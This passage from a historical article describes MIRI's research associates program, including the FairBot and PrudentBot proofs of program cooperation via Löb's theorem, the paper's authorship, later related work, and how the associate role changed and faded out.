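It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each program's choice depends on the other's. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". □A means "Peano arithmetic proves A", and ∧ means "and". Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

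1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). If there is a proof that both cooperate, there is a proof for each of them.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Peano arithmetic therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so they do. The proof relies on FairBot cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. By the same argument, a program that cooperated unless it could prove that its opponent would defect would defect against itself. Slepnev was the first to prove that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft. The proof does not require the two programs to have the same code, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

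FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. This costs it a point, since CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

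CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. The stronger system is Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The added axiom is necessary because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it has no proofs of false statements. If PrudentBot used ordinary Peano arithmetic for both conditions, it would not cooperate with itself.

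The test against DefectBot cannot simply be left out. Suppose a program's choice depends only on what it can prove about how the opponent treats it. If it can prove that it cooperates with FairBot, it can also prove that FairBot cooperates in return. It then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with both.

The paper uses a deliberately silly example to argue that FairBot shouldn't cooperate with CooperateBot just to repay its kindness. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect people, and the virus can stay mild or mutate into something worse. The payoffs can form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always "cooperates" by staying mild, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it. The case would be different if the virus could predict what the person would do and mutate accordingly.

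### Who did what

At the April 2013 workshop, LaVictoire's work on Masquerade developed into the paper. LaVictoire gave the other participants a tutorial, and their changes to Masquerade led to the general idea of a modal agent, a program whose choice depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent treats it and certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. LaVictoire and Bárász looked for a way to check such agents' choices by computer, and Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program to do it. Near the end of the workshop, Christiano invented PrudentBot, which MIRI called the star of the paper.

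LaVictoire posted a draft on LessWrong in June. In December, Fallenstein noticed that the paper had not properly shown that two modal agents' choices depend only on their logical descriptions, and supplied the missing arguments. LaVictoire released the revised paper in January 2014 with six authors: Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also lists a version from a workshop at the 2014 AAAI artificial intelligence conference, with the authors in a different order.

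The associates contributed several of the main parts of the work, including the original FairBot proof, PrudentBot and some of the checking software. But LaVictoire, who may or may not have been an associate, connected these parts and wrote the drafts. The work also depended on in-person meetings that the institute hosted and supported.

### Limits and later work

Bárász and colleagues did not find a program that does best against every opponent. None exists, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes that program in particular. Limiting the contest to modal agents does not solve this. TrollBot is a modal agent that cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot.

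Another problem is that some opponents are too complicated for a given modal agent to predict. The paper describes a series of FairBot variants that rely on stronger and stronger axioms. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with variants far enough along the series. LaVictoire had planned to include a full proof, but at the September workshop the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that it was harder than expected. Herreshoff's attempt to fix it grew too long, and the published paper has only an outline.

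The setting is also artificial. Each program must receive the other's true source code, and the search for proofs can take far too long to be practical. The paper warns against applying the theorems directly to people, and considers even governments and companies a difficult case. It answers "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents would now cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. LaVictoire told Muehlhauser that the result was at least a hint that good communication could make cooperation possible without the usual costs of enforcement and punishment.

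In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch, who had attended the April and July workshops, dealt with the unlimited search for proofs. The 2014 paper had stated that FairBot would still cooperate with itself if it checked only proofs up to a large enough length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate. Their search always ends, although it may still be very long.

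Programs can also cooperate without proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) builds on a method that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. In its simplest form, a program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. If both players use this program with a probability of 5%, the chain of simulations is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates outright, and the others copy it. This method still needs the opponent's source code. In games more general than the Prisoner's Dilemma, it also supports far fewer outcomes than programs can achieve in principle.

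Access to source code is more realistic for AI agents than for people. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests treating the prompts people give to language models as the programs, which the models then carry out. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation in a study of AI agents whose strategies depend on one another's. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept.

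The survey also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of cooperation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and can automatically generate the proofs for pairs of programs. In November 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proved again that a FairBot with a limit on proof length cooperates with itself and cannot be exploited. It also used Löb's theorem to solve several problems that Critch and colleagues had left open and to show that one of their examples was wrong.

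## What did the institute gain, and how did the program end?

In a progress report of 6 April 2012, MIRI (2012) said that the institute's research fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than they had published in all past years combined. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) repeated the claim. Neither gave a number or a list of papers, so the size of the increase is unclear.

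### The publications of 2012

The September newsletter thanked eight people for their recent research. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Salamon, Shulman and Helm were staff, and Dewey and Joshua Fox were associates. Sotala had just moved from associate to full-time research fellow, working from Helsinki. The table, which is probably incomplete, lists publications that may have contributed to the claim.

| Author | Position in 2012 | Publication |
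|---|---|---|
| Kaj Sotala | Associate by April, research fellow by September | Two articles in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* |
| Joshua Fox | Associate | An article with Roman Yampolskiy |
| Bill Hibbard | Associate by about the end of the year | Two conference papers |
| Daniel Dewey | Associate | A chapter in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* |
| Carl Shulman | Staff | *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, with Nick Bostrom |
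| Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon | Staff | *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* |
| Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm | Staff | *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* |

Six of these nine publications came from people who were associates at some point in 2012. The associates' share of the April total may have been smaller, because Hibbard may not have joined by then and the institute may not have counted his conference papers. It is also unclear whether to count Sotala as an associate. The institute first called him a "new" associate in its April report, published on 8 May, a month after the claim. By the time it repeated the claim in September, he was on the staff.

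Some of the work also took longer than the institute expected. According to Timelines, *Singularity Hypotheses*, which included chapters by both staff and associates, was published on 3 April 2013.

### Would the associates have written these papers anyway?

Several of the papers would probably have been written without the program. Sotala's two articles were already forthcoming when the institute described him as a new associate, so he must have done most of the research earlier. Giving him the title let the institute count two more papers without any new research.

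Dewey's chapter is a better example of the institute's influence. It seems to have come out of a project on containing superintelligence that the institute proposed for funding in 2010. But the proposal predates the earliest known mention of Dewey as an associate, and probably the program itself.

The institute's July 2012 list of achievements also included progress in decision theory made "via LessWrong.com and our research associates" (MIRI 2012). Slepnev was posting about the subject more than a year before he became an associate, so he might well have continued without the title. The institute's workshops made it possible for him and the others to work together in one place for a week, which would have been harder to arrange on their own, but people did not have to be associates to attend.

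### Criticism of the institute's output

The institute already had a reputation for promising papers that arrived late or not at all. A LessWrong reader asked, apparently in 2011, what had happened to the academic papers the institute proposed in its 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, a fundraiser with a list of projects that donors could support. Shulman replied that the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on them, through the visiting fellows program or otherwise. He said that versions of many of the papers now existed, after great delays, and that the institute had also failed to deliver the progress reporting it had planned.

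A paper on philanthropy to reduce the risks of AI shows the difficulty of relying on outsiders. The institute assigned it to an external author, who never delivered it, and then to someone else, who had not finished it. Organizations have little hold over people who do not depend on them for income, and this included the institute's associates.

Shulman's reply also contained a partial defense. Some delays were not the authors' fault. Organizers canceled a conference that had accepted one paper, and a journal canceled a special issue, leaving two other papers without a venue. Other projects had led to conference papers. Donors had also helped little, since they paid specifically for only two papers and gave most of their money to general funds.

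On 11 May 2012, five weeks after the institute's claim about publications, Karnofsky published a long review on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. More papers would have answered only part of such criticism, because a publication count does not show whether the research makes AI safer.

This became the main subject when Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in October 2013, along with the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky says he often complained to Steinhardt and Amodei about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. When he asked what Christiano was working on, Muehlhauser answered that Christiano was developing the probabilistic approach to truth from the first logic workshop and writing it up for a journal.

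By then MIRI had changed direction, announcing in April 2013 that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Muehlhauser said he preferred technical research to strategy because nobody else seemed likely to do it, and because it might produce strategic insights that thinking about strategy alone would not. He said it also attracted stronger thinkers and helped MIRI make more progress with academics. Other organizations had meanwhile taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on strategy and community building.

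Steinhardt was not convinced that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI was attracting the right community, and whether its results would be useful to others or only to a team MIRI might assemble. Yudkowsky wanted a community of people who would do the research themselves. He did not expect to make a careless AI project safe by handing it finished results decades later. On that view, outside collaborators were valuable mainly as future members of a research team, and several associates later joined MIRI's staff.

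### From associate to staff

Benja Fallenstein was still an associate in late 2013, when MIRI announced a working paper that Fallenstein had written with Alex Mennen, a student at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper was about predicting when human-level AI would arrive, so the associates' work extended beyond logic.

By early 2014, MIRI had invited Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google in Seattle, to become an associate. He planned to do the research while keeping his job, but in March 2014 MIRI announced that he and Fallenstein had joined the staff. About a year after the invitation, Soares reported that he had written twelve papers, nine of them as the main author, which suggests that MIRI could get much more from a researcher without another job.

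The March announcement also mentioned "our many research associates", with whom MIRI continued to collaborate on a smaller scale. Soares, who became executive director in 2015, was asked that year how MIRI measured its success. Writing as So8res, he included the number of research associates alongside papers, conferences and technical results.

### Paid associates

The program changed most in 2015, when MIRI used the success of its summer fundraiser to make "research associate" a paid position. The fundraiser brought in $632,011 and was MIRI's most successful up to then. According to MIRI's *2015 in Review* (2016), associates had previously been "mostly unpaid collaborators" whose involvement varied. The new associates were researchers at other institutions who spent a significant amount of time on projects for MIRI. The review does not include their pay, and "mostly" leaves open whether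 a few earlier associates were paid.

MIRI named seven people who had made significant contributions as associates that year. Sotala was one of them, so he had become an associate again after his time on the staff.

| Name | Work from this period | Later position at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Probabilities for mathematical statements | Joined the staff in December 2015 |
| Abram Demski | Probabilities for mathematical statements | Accepted a research fellowship in September 2016 |
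| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | The limits of self-reflection | Joined the staff in June 2017 |
| Ramana Kumar | Computer-checked proofs about self-reference | Unclear |
| Kaj Sotala | Human concepts and values | Unclear |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI systems that people can safely interrupt | On the list of associates in December 2024 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Approximate answers to very hard computations | On the list of associates in December 2024 |

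Some of this research continued the work of the early workshops. Kumar and Fallenstein returned to the Löbian obstacle. They used HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each one trusts the next. In such a chain, every system could trust its successor to do a task, and the task would never get done. The construction therefore works only if a task cannot be passed down the chain forever. MIRI considered it a partial solution.

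Garrabrant's work led to a larger result. The problem was how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Two requirements seem natural:

- The probabilities should respect known logical relationships. If a calculation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to no more than 1.
- They should also reflect patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should come to expect 3 and 8 equally often, even without a proof that this is so.

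In 2015 MIRI's researchers found a separate method for each requirement, but the two methods seemed incompatible. In 2016 Garrabrant, by then on the staff, found a single method, logical induction, that met both. It treats probabilities like prices in a market that traders cannot exploit. MIRI's *2016 in Review* (2017) called it by far the institute's largest advance on the problem. Benson-Tilsen was a co-author and still had the title of associate in October 2016, when *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* listed the staff and associates who would answer readers' questions.

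Kosoy approached the same problem independently. Some quantities are well defined but would take far too long to compute, and Kosoy developed a way to define the best approximation a computer could find in a reasonable time. Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. It was one of two papers MIRI counted at the 2016 meeting of UAI, a leading AI conference.

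The paid program also helped MIRI recruit. Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen were all associates before they took research posts, when the whole research team had only six or seven members. MIRI (2016) announced that Demski would become a fellow, provided he first finished his doctorate. MIRI also offered Mihály Bárász a job after its 2015 workshops and summer program. He planned to join later, but it is unclear whether he did.

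Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, reviewed five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. It then recommended a grant of $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research", and noted that the work was especially hard to evaluate. MIRI called the reviews "generally quite critical" but hoped to make a better case in later discussions. The reviews covered MIRI's research as a whole, not the associates' work in particular.

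### The end of the program

No closing notice is known, and the program may have ended gradually. Soares is the last person known to have joined on the original terms, as a volunteer with another job. MIRI ended that arrangement in 2015 when it decided to pay associates, although some people may have kept the title without pay.

The seven names from 2015 are the last firm evidence that MIRI was adding associates. The 2016 review mentions Kosoy and Armstrong but no new associates. By then MIRI could afford more staff. It raised $2,285,200 in 2016 and had created a junior post, assistant research fellow, with a term of one or two years, so people who might once have started as associates could now start as employees. Judging by the lack of later names, MIRI probably stopped recruiting associates in 2016 or soon after.

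The title itself lasted much longer. In a LessWrong comment written no later than May 2024, Kosoy explained that being an associate meant receiving funding from MIRI without being an employee or knowing about its internal affairs. Kosoy also criticized MIRI as too secretive and argued that it needed more outside criticism.

A December 2024 copy of MIRI's *Our Team* page still lists research associates, but only two, Armstrong and Kosoy. Both had other posts by then, Armstrong as a co-founder of the company Aligned AI and Kosoy as an engineer at Epicycle Technologies. The page is weak evidence that they were still active associates, because parts of it were years out of date. For example, it described Demski as still completing a doctorate he had expected to finish before starting at MIRI in late 2016 or early 2017. Around the time of this copy, a MIRI staff member acknowledged that the page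 needed updating.

MIRI's priorities had also changed again. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, and more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It continued to support some technical research but had less reason to look for outside mathematicians.

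MIRI had redesigned its team page by March 2026. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Team* lists Fallenstein among the staff but not Armstrong. Armstrong may still have held the title, since the old page did not count associates as staff either. The title was last known to be in use in December 2024, and it is unclear when, or whether, MIRI formally dropped it.

Several early associates stayed in the field. Dewey became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to an article he wrote with Russell and Tegmark. By 2016 he worked at Open Philanthropy, where he and a colleague recommended MIRI to donors. Christiano continued to work with MIRI's researchers and co-wrote a 2015 paper on how agents can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves.

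MIRI's most recent program for outside researchers was on AI governance. In December 2025, *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered eight-week fellowships at $1,200 a week, planned for early 2026. Fellows would spend the first week in Berkeley, with flights and housing paid, and then work mostly from home, 40 hours a week. MIRI ran a governance fellowship that summer, partly to find new staff, but according to *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*, MIRI does not plan another in the near future.
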